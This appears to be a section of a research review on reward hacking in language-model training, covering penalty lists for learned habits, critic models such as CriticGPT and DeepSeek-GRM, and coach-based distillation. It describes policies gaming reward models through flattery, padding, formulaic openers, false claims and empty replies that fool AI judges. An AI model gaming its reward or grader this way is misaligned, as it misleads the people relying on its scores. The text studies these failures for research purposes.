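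The table compares 200 steps of training with and without the penalties. MindEval is scored from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark, from 0 to 100.

| | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval), best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench), best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final score with Dynalize was higher than the best score without it, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. The reward models, by contrast, gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties. No people rated the trained policies. GLM 5.2 graded the benchmarks and had also written the penalties, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other AI judges found a similar or larger advantage on the same counselling conversations.

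#### The habits it found

Dynalize added 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in writing. The counselling penalties covered asking several questions in one reply, putting filler before a question, giving unrequested lectures on psychology, and offering menus of options. One of the writing penalties was for plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. Without penalties, most counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

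The habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. After training without penalties, 59% of the reasoning for stories named the online forum the prompts came from, up from 1%.

Dynalize reduced these habits but did not eliminate them. On new conversations, the final counselling policy trained without penalties triggered more than four of the 20 per reply on average, while the one trained with Dynalize triggered fewer than two. "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize until a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect.

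In one test conversation, a client said that irritation had "kinda" taken over. The policy trained without penalties wrote a long reply that began with "Okay", summarised the client's week and listed exercises to try. The policy trained with Dynalize began with "Got it" and asked what the client had done, said or felt as the irritation built up. The second reply is shorter and easier to answer, but "Got it" is arguably filler too.

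About half of the counselling gain came from the part of MindEval that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the score for that part was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 without it. Dynalize penalises much the same faults, so a large gain is unsurprising. The other four scores were also higher with Dynalize, including clinical accuracy, which was 3.73 compared with 3.54 without it.

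#### When warmth is useful

Some of the penalised habits can be good practice in small amounts. Restating what a client said shows that the counsellor was listening, and reassurance can make an exercise less daunting. Dynalize penalised both when GLM 5.2 rated them excessive, for example when a reply contained three or more sentences of restatement before a question.

The psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may have valued some of the penalized habits. GLM 5.2 was instructed to leave real quality alone, but it is a general language model and had to identify which of the rewarded habits were faults. MindEval's score for the therapeutic relationship rose from 3.51 to 3.79, which suggests that the penalties did not make the replies too cold. That score also comes from an AI judge, and patients or psychologists might disagree with it.

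### Teaching the reward model about its faults

The list of penalties could also be used to create training data for a better reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and labelled the penalty-free reply as better. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 before retraining the reward model.

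A new policy trained with the new reward model still went wrong. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and Dynalize found mostly different faults this time. The problem didn't show in the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, which was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. Adding Dynalize's penalties to the new reward model again gave better results than using it alone.

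Retraining the reward model once may not be enough, because the policy keeps changing afterwards. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step of training on mathematics. A program picks one of the policy's correct solutions, and a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher. The program misses many correct solutions written in unusual formats, but 96% of those it accepts are right, so the new labels are reliable.

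The small model Llama-3.2-1B averaged 38.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Its average fell to 24.8% after training with a fixed reward model and rose to 42.7% with one updated at every step. Using only the program's verdicts as the reward gave 42.2%, almost as high as with the updated reward model. The method also needs such a program. Counselling has none, so the labels for each update would have to come from people or another AI judge, whose own preferences could then enter the reward model.

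## Does a critic model that must name faults judge better?

Evaluators that write out an answer's faults before scoring it have picked the better answer somewhat more often than ordinary reward models, although in one comparison they did worse on questions of correctness. Critics have also helped people find bugs in code. But they also report faults that don't exist, and training a critic to write critiques that sound good again rewards wording over substance, this time in the critiques.

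A *critic* is a model that writes out what is wrong with an answer. Making an evaluator name a specific fault is meant to leave it less room to reward tone. A judge asked only for a score can give the warm basil answer an 8 without any reason. A critic would have to write something like "names no likely cause and gives the owner nothing to do", and a high score would look inconsistent with that criticism.

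Requiring a critic to name faults can fail if the score doesn't depend on the critique, or if the critic looks for errors but not omissions. In the second case, the problem is that the plain basil answer makes several claims a critic could dispute, while the warm one makes almost none.

Developers use critiques to help score an answer, to guide its revision, or to help a person judge it. Constitutional AI used critiques for revision, although its large models revised answers nearly as well without critiques.

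### Writing the critique before the score

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without writing anything. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that first writes a critique of the answer. An added layer then calculates the reward from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

To train it, the team had a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, choose the better of two answers to each prompt and write a critique of both. The team fine-tuned models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to imitate these critiques. Each fine-tuned model then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and the team trained the reward layer on these critiques, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

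On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, the critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger one. When the models picked the best of 16 new answers, the critiques raised the win rate by only 1.84 and 0.89 points. Training the reward layer on the large model's critiques instead of the model's own lowered these win rates by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the critiques had added. The reward layer evidently has to be trained on critiques like those it will receive in use.

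The 405-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and the example critiques, and it also graded the best-of-16 test. The ordinary reward models learned from its labels but not its critiques. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on a stronger model's critiques rather than from writing a critique before scoring.

Poor critiques can make a reward model worse. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested adding other models' critiques to the data for a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered the reward model's RewardBench score for reasoning from 54.5% to 43.1%, while critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 75.0%. For a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter model, even the weak critiques raised the reasoning score, from 71.8% to 73.9%.

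### DeepSeek's self-written principles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, an evaluator without a reward layer that Liu, Wang and colleagues built at DeepSeek. Given a prompt and one or more answers, the model writes principles for judging them, then a critique based on those principles, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. A program reads the scores from the text. For the basil question, the principles might be to identify a likely cause and to suggest something the owner can do.

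These principles resemble a rubric, but the evaluator writes them after seeing the answers, so it could choose ones that suit the answer it already prefers. Writing its own principles also didn't help GPT-4o on one set of difficult chat comparisons, where its accuracy was 76.1% without them and 75.9% with them. Keeping only the principles that had led to the right verdict raised accuracy to 77.8%, but that filter requires knowing the right verdict in advance.

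The team therefore trained the evaluator to write better principles and critiques. They first fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, on sample judgements that scored the better answer highest. They then trained it further with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when it scored the right answer highest and −1 when it didn't. Some of the fine-tuning samples came from prompts that revealed the right answer, which sometimes led to shortcuts in the critiques.

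Once trained, the evaluator can judge the same answers several times, writing new principles each time, and a program adds up the scores. Suppose its first critique gives both basil answers a 7. After four critiques, the plain answer might have scores of 7, 8, 6 and 8, totaling 29, and the warm answer 7, 6, 7 and 5, totaling 25. The totals break the tie and depend less on any one choice of principles. The team also trained a second reward model to predict which critiques were reliable, and used it to discard half of them before adding up the scores.

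The table compares evaluators built on Gemma-2-27B. RewardBench and RMB test a range of tasks, and PPE has one part for preferences and another for answers that can be checked for correctness. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
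| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM had the best average, and with 32 filtered critiques it also beat GPT-4o's 71.3%. But the ordinary reward model did best on correctness, the clearest test of substance. Requiring an evaluator to name faults doesn't help if it can't detect them.

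Sampling eight critiques raised Critique-out-Loud's average only from 68.5% to 68.8%, while DeepSeek-GRM's rose from 67.9% to 70.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain to Critique-out-Loud's scores, which hardly varied between samples even though its critiques varied a lot. This suggests that its reward layer made limited use of the critiques' content, so a critique that named serious faults would not guarantee a low score.

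All these results are for fixed answers, because Liu and colleagues leave training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. Zhao and colleagues tested judges with empty responses and found that writing out their reasoning did not reliably protect the judges from being fooled.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

DeepSeek's training rewards only the verdict. A critic that prefers the plain basil answer because it "sounds direct" earns the same +1 as one that prefers it because it identifies overwatering. The critic could therefore keep favoring certain wording and choose the worse answer whenever that answer uses it.

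Human critiques offer a way to check the reasons too. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on two answers into a checklist and splits the critic's text into separate claims. It then matches claims to checklist items, using each at most once, and calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

where *M* is the total strength of the matches, *a* the number of claims and *h* the number of items on the checklist. If a critic makes six claims and three of them fully match a checklist of four, it scores 0.6. Adding ten nitpicks would lower the score to 0.3. The measure therefore penalises both missed faults and padding, but it would also penalise a critic for finding a real fault that the person had overlooked.

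### Helping a person find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI trained to help people check code written by ChatGPT. The critic quotes passages from an answer and comments on each.

To create training data, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered. OpenAI points out that someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has caught it. The team then trained the critic with ordinary RLHF, using the rankings as labels.

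The inserted bugs made it harder for a critique to win on style alone. McAleese and colleagues note that style affects which critiques people prefer, and that contractors may struggle to verify obscure complaints. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and agreed more when they had one. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

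CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. Contractors judging the critiques preferred those written by models to those written by people more than 80% of the time. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

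The team also compared written critiques with bare scores by training classifiers that only estimated the probability that a piece of code was sound. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This is good evidence that, at least in code, writing a critique can reveal problems that a score alone would not show.

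#### Invented bugs and nitpicks

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. Suppose each comment independently has a 20% chance of catching the bug and a 10% chance of being a false report. Four comments would have a 59% chance of catching the bug and a 34% chance of including at least one false report. With eight comments, those chances would be 83% and 57%.

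OpenAI's team controlled this balance with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + m \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger *m* selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. The team doesn't know which setting would produce the best training data. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but far more than people did.

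One of the printed examples contains both a useful comment and a nitpick. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. CriticGPT also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write", although the task did not require writing to files.

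People can remove some of CriticGPT's false alarms. When contractors started from its critique, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were much more thorough than the ones people wrote alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs.

#### Where the critic was less convincing

The team also tried CriticGPT on mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have influenced the reviewers.

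An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find the correct solutions and the critic wrote only one critique of each.

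They also did not train a policy on labels from people who had used the critic. They assume that catching more bugs would improve training, but warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases into the labels.

### Rewarding a critic for the revised answer

If a reward model or judge grades critiques by how good they sound, a critic can learn to write confident, detailed critiques that are wrong. Where an answer can be tested, developers can avoid this by rewarding the critic for how well the revised answer does on the test. *RL4F* (2023) describes an early version, in which a critic learned from how well GPT-3 did after receiving the critic's feedback.

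Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. A generator writes a solution, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The generator's parameters stay fixed, so GRPO can compare several critiques of the same solution. A critic that praises a broken program gets no reward unless the generator fixes the program anyway.

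Most critiques by an untrained model don't lead to a successful revision, so the team first had the critic write critiques based on test results. They then fine-tuned it to write similar critiques without seeing the results. Both the critic and the generator began as Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used 18,820 problems.

The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The last two columns give percentages of all solutions.

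| Critic | Passed all tests | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Same, five rounds of revision | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

In one round, the trained critic fixed about as many wrong solutions as GPT-4o did, but it did better overall because it broke fewer correct ones. The untrained critic's false alarms did more damage as the rounds went on. On MBPP+, a set of easier problems, five rounds of its criticism lowered the pass rate from 77.8% to 76.0%.

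This damage is a drawback of telling a critic only to find fault. The prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), for example, bans praise and encouragement and limits the critic to one or two suggestions. That prevents flattery and long lists of nitpicks, but it also gives the critic no way to say that an answer is fine. By contrast, Xie and colleagues' critic ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and revision stops once it judges the solution correct.

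The trained critic also helped a stronger generator. Five rounds of its feedback raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, one round of feedback raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.3% to 33.4% with the trained critic, but to 35.4% with the untrained critic.

The models' size also mattered. In a trial with untrained critics that could see the test results, a 7-billion-parameter critic lowered the pass rate of a generator of the same size by a third, while a 32-billion-parameter critic raised the pass rate of a 32-billion-parameter generator by half.

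Even with a reliable test, the critic learns only what the test measures. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Coder's solutions timed out after the trained critic's feedback, compared with 10.5% without feedback. A reward based on the final program also doesn't show that the critic diagnosed the fault correctly, since advice to start again may work just as well. *Critique-RL* (2025) therefore trains critics both to tell good answers from bad ones and to give helpful feedback.

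Some checks are expensive, such as running an experiment to see whether an idea for a machine-learning system works. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a trained critic predicts the result instead. It judges each idea 16 times, and the idea earns +1 if most of the verdicts are "improve" and −1 otherwise. Policies trained on this reward learned without any experiments being run during training, most clearly on a graph-generation task.

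### Critics for writing

No test can show that a story or a research report has improved. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best reward in such cases. It first compares critics of different sizes. An AI judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but the revisions by the model being critiqued improved little more with them than with the smaller critics' critiques, which suggests that a critique can look better without being more useful.

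The team trained three critics, each with 8 billion parameters. They rewarded the first for the quality of its critiques, the second for how much the revision improved the text, and the third with a score called TAIScore. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, was the judge for all three. For TAIScore, it used the instruction, first draft, critique and revision to give a rating from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

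Each critic then commented on the same first drafts by Qwen3-8B, which averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored by an AI evaluator. The table shows how much Qwen3-8B's revisions improved on those drafts.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different text | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b critic | +1.49 |
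| Critic rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 |

About two thirds of the improvement with the untrained critic would have happened without any critique. Rewarding a critic for better revisions can therefore credit it with improvements the policy would have made anyway. To guard against this, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a revision prompt that forbids any change the critique doesn't explicitly call for.

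Kim and colleagues next used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. They then scored new texts that it wrote without a critic's help. Its score rose to 75.18 with the critic rewarded for critique quality, 75.41 with the untrained gpt-oss-120b critic, and 75.96 with TAIScore. Alternating between training the critic and the policy over three rounds raised the score to 76.72, probably because the critic's advice kept up with the policy's changing weaknesses.

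People also preferred the texts from the policy trained with the TAIScore critic. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they chose that policy's text for 35 prompts and the text from the policy trained with the untrained critic for 7. The sample was small, and the students' taste for length or polish may have influenced their choices, but the comparison doesn't depend on an AI judge.

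TAIScore itself does. If a critic model faulted the plain basil answer for not acknowledging the owner's concern, the policy could add "What a thoughtful question!" The revised answer would follow the advice and be warmer. The judge would still have to determine that the missing compliment was not a real weakness, and evaluators already get this judgement about wording and substance wrong.

Kim and colleagues checked the judge, gpt-oss-120b, by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two models rated the same revision best for 89.5% of the prompts. This makes it less likely that the judge's choices reflect a quirk of gpt-oss-120b, but both models could still favor the same wording.

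## Does a coach model that gives advice instead of a score avoid the problem?

Training on advice avoids some faults of training on a score, but the experiments so far do not show that it keeps a policy from learning flattery or padding. In the main comparison, policies trained on a coach's advice usually scored higher than policies trained on ratings from the same model. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers did not report how long or flattering those answers were.

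A *coach* is a model that assesses an answer and writes advice, which the policy learns from directly. A critic's comments also contain advice, but the policy usually learns from a score or a revised answer based on them.

### Earlier ways of learning from written feedback

The simplest method is to have a model revise an answer using the feedback, then train it to imitate the revision. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version that imitates the best of several revisions. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 28.0% to 42.1%. GRPO raised it to 55.1%, using only a program that checked whether the final answers were correct. Imitation did worse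 even though the written feedback in this test included the correct answer, and so contained more information than the program's check.

A reward model can also return text. In the 2025 conference paper *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained one to turn the rejected answer of a pair into the preferred one, and to copy a preferred answer unchanged. Their "language feedback" is a corrected answer, which they convert back into numbers. Each token in the policy's answer gets +1 until the corrected version first differs. After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would not have written it and 0 otherwise. In a dialogue summarisation test, training with an ordinary reward model made a 7-billion-parameter policy's summaries 12% longer, while training with the new one left their length almost unchanged. Both kinds of score were necessary, since in a separate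 safety test a policy trained only on the penalties wrote nothing 86% of the time.

### From an answer to advice

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research method that trains the policy without any reward. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, the coach receives the prompt, the answer and a rubric. It discusses how well the answer meets each criterion, rates it from 1 to 10, and then writes general advice for similar tasks, which is the only part of its output used in training.

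In one example, a user asked for a chapter of a Morocco guidebook, and the policy called the country, its food and its culture "amazing" in a single sentence. The coach advised using varied, specific descriptions and supporting abstract claims with concrete details. It did not mention Morocco because it is instructed to give strategies that also apply to other answers.

Next, a copy of the policy, called the teacher, receives the advice followed by the original prompt. The teacher does not write an answer of its own. Instead, the team runs the policy's answer through it and records the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens at every point. The policy, which does not have the advice in its prompt, learns to match these probabilities by minimising

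$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the policy's answer, |*y*| is its length in tokens, and *y*₍<t₎ is the part before position *t*. The advice, *e*, appears only on the teacher's side. The policy's next-token probabilities are π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters that training changes, and the teacher's are π_teacher. D_KL is the same divergence as in the drift penalty. The formula averages it over the positions in an answer, and 𝔼 averages the result over prompts and answers.

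Suppose the policy begins its answer about the basil with "What", as in "What a thoughtful question!", 60% of the time and with "The" 40%. If the advice is to start with the most likely cause, the teacher might give "What" a probability of 20% and "The" 80%. The divergence at this position is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38, and training reduces it by making "What" less likely.

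GRPO assigns the same advantage to a compliment and the good advice that follows it. With a coach, each token position has its own target, so one update can make the compliment less likely and the remark about drainage more likely. Wang and colleagues' on-policy distillation also works token by token, but it uses a larger model as the teacher, whereas the teacher here is the starting policy with the advice added.

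### How much information advice can carry

Ye and colleagues argue that advice works better because it can carry more information. A choice among ten ratings carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. For advice of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, the upper limit is

$$1024 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 1024 \times 17.2 \approx 17{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

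That is more than 5,000 times as much as a rating. The difference should matter most for good answers. If a judge gives all eight basil answers a 9, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if only one explains how to check the soil. A coach could still recommend adding that explanation to the other seven.

The team points out that 17,600 bits measures how much information the text could hold, not how much usable guidance it contains, because ordinary language is repetitive and a coach may draw poor lessons from an answer. The calculation also counts every possible sequence of 1,024 tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Capacity doesn't depend on the quality of the advice either, so a page on flattering the user has the same capacity as a page on checking facts.

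Some ties between ratings occur because the judge gives whole numbers. A probability-weighted average of the judge's possible ratings, like the one Lee and colleagues used, can separate two answers that would both have received a 9. Ye and colleagues compared their coach with a judge that gave whole numbers, so their results do not show how much of the coach's advantage a finer scale would remove.

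They also illustrate the argument with a toy model that chooses among 200 tokens. When it learned from a reward with five levels, the model gave equal probability to all tokens at the top level, although some were better than others. When it learned directly from the ideal probabilities, it recovered these differences, but a real coach might not be able to provide such a perfect description of the target. The team presents the model as an intuition, not as a proof that scores must fail.

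### Advice compared with ratings

The main experiment used 7,500 requests that real users sent to a chatbot, and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each. Ye and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on either advice or ratings. The feedback came from GPT-4o or a frozen copy of the starting model. Both kinds of training used the same rubrics and the same number of answers.

GPT-4o graded all the results below. "WildChat" is a set of 250 new requests from the same source, and the other four columns are benchmarks that the team did not use in training. Each score is the average of a run's three best checkpoints.

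| Policy and feedback | WildChat | AlpacaEval | WildBench | Arena-Hard | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Own ratings | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| Own advice | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o's advice | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B before training | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
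| Own ratings | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| Own advice | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o's advice | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

Advice did better than ratings in 18 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one. Ratings did better only for Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o's feedback, where they scored 38.2 and advice scored 37.4. Some of the other differences are just as small, and the table has no margins of error. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and WildBench. A copy of the policy could serve as the coach, so these gains do not depend on a stronger model's knowledge, although GPT-4o did write the rubrics.

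A stronger coach did not always help. Both policies scored higher on WildChat with GPT-4o's advice than with their own, but OLMo scored lower with it on all four other benchmarks. GPT-4o also graded the WildChat answers against rubrics, so part of the gain there may come from using the same model as coach and grader. Ye and colleagues say that a stronger proprietary evaluator confirmed the main trends, but they give no figures.

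### Critiques, rubrics and fixed directives

In a smaller experiment, the team changed what the teacher received. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the coach was Qwen3-4B. One version gave the teacher the coach's full critique, including the score. Another gave it only the rubric, without a coach. In a third, the coach had to choose one of nine fixed directives, such as "be more concise" or "improve factual accuracy". If it failed to return one, the teacher got no advice, which made ten possible outcomes, as many as on the rating scale. The last column shows accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check. The team used it to see whether the policy was losing other abilities.

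| Training | WildChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Ratings | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Complete critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Rubric only | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Fixed directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Capacity alone cannot explain these results, so the way training uses the information must matter too. Free-form advice did better than the fixed directives, as the argument predicts. But the directives did worse than ratings of equal capacity, and a complete critique can carry at least as much information as advice drawn from it.

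Most of the improvement on WildChat did not require a coach. The rubric alone added 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for advice. But the rubric also lowered the IFEval score. Ye and colleagues think a prompt full of evaluation leads the teacher to write more like an evaluator, and that the policy then imitates that style. General advice avoids this side effect, which may be its main benefit here.

The teacher normally stays the same throughout training. When the team replaced it with the latest policy after each pass through the data, Qwen3-8B's WildChat score rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its IFEval accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts, with the original model as the teacher and no advice, raised accuracy to 79.9% without lowering the WildChat score.

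### Does advice reduce reward hacking?

Ye and colleagues claim that advice avoids the problem. Their evidence is that training Qwen3-8B on ratings raised its score more than training it on advice did when they tested it on 1,000 of the training prompts, but advice produced larger gains on new WildChat requests, AlpacaEval and WildBench. The pattern was similar when GPT-4o gave the feedback.

This is good evidence that training on ratings fitted the policy more closely to particular prompts, but weak evidence about flattery, because a compliment can open almost any answer. If a policy learned to flatter and the grader scored flattery higher, the scores would rise on new prompts too, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

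The evaluation could also have missed other signs of reward hacking. The AlpacaEval win rates don't use the correction for length that Dubois and colleagues developed, so longer answers could account for part of the gains. Averaging the three best checkpoints leaves out any decline late in training, which is how reward hacking appeared in the counselling experiment. The paper's appendices contain prompts, rubrics and sample advice, but no human ratings or tests of flattery or length.

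A stronger argument for the method is that it gives the policy something specific to match. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards anything that earns a higher reward, including the empty "Thought Process:" replies that Zhao and colleagues observed. A teacher with a question and some advice in its prompt would be very unlikely to stop after that phrase. If it gave stopping there a probability of one in a million, a policy that always did so would have a divergence from the teacher of 13.8 nats at the final token, and no reward could offset it. The method should therefore protect well against empty or garbled answers, at least while the teacher stays fixed.

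A coach model does not protect against a habit that its own advice recommends. Some of the sample advice concerns wording more than substance. The coach recommended ending a disclaimer on a mental-wellness app with an offer to adapt the text, "demonstrating helpfulness beyond the literal request". In advice on technical reports, it wrote that appropriate terminology "shows a deep understanding of the subject". Its advice on factual questions was better, recommending precise figures and direct answers without needless elaboration. These few samples show that the coach's advice can favour wording over substance, but not how often it does.

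Advice that recurs across prompts is likely to have the most effect, because the policy has to match the teacher without being given the advice. Suppose the teacher opens with a compliment 90% of the time when the advice recommends warmth and 10% of the time otherwise. If half of the advice recommends warmth, the policy minimises its average divergence from the teacher by opening with a compliment 50% of the time. If all of the advice recommends warmth, the policy moves to 90%, even for users who only want a factual answer.

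People can at least read the advice. A developer can't see a reward model's half-point bonus for compliments in any single score, but could find and remove a coach's written recommendation to add them. A model might also be less likely to recommend flattery in written advice than to overrate it in a score. Ye and colleagues did not test either possibility. They acknowledge that a biased or poorly calibrated feedback model is a separate source of reward hacking, which more detailed feedback does not fix.

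### Using the rubric without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) measured length and false claims for a similar method. The teacher is a frozen copy of the policy, prompted with the rubric and told to meet its criteria without mentioning them. The policy writes one answer per prompt and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, as in Ye and colleagues' rubric-only version. The training uses no judge.

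This method directly uses the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised the starting models' rubric scores by 31 to 46 points. Self-distillation teaches the policy to produce some of the same content without the rubric. It closed about 20% of the gap on the medical questions and 11% on the science questions.

Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, on four small models. GPT-5.4 graded the results. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. The team treats differences of less than a point as ties because most configurations had only one training run. GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone.

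The clearer difference was in length. At their best checkpoints, the two Qwen2.5 models wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long after GRPO as after self-distillation. For the two Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, self-distillation did not consistently give shorter answers.

GPT-5.4 also checked the claims in one model's answers to 300 medical questions. The table gives averages per answer.

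| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 21.1 | 17.3 | 45.1% |
| After self-distillation | 16.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |

Self-distillation added more correct claims than false ones, unlike GRPO. But false claims still nearly doubled under self-distillation, even though it doesn't use a judge's score, perhaps because the teacher had the rubric in its prompt and tried to cover points that the small model lacked enough knowledge about. GPT-5.4 checked the claims using its own medical knowledge, without a web search, and the team treats these checks only as supporting evidence.

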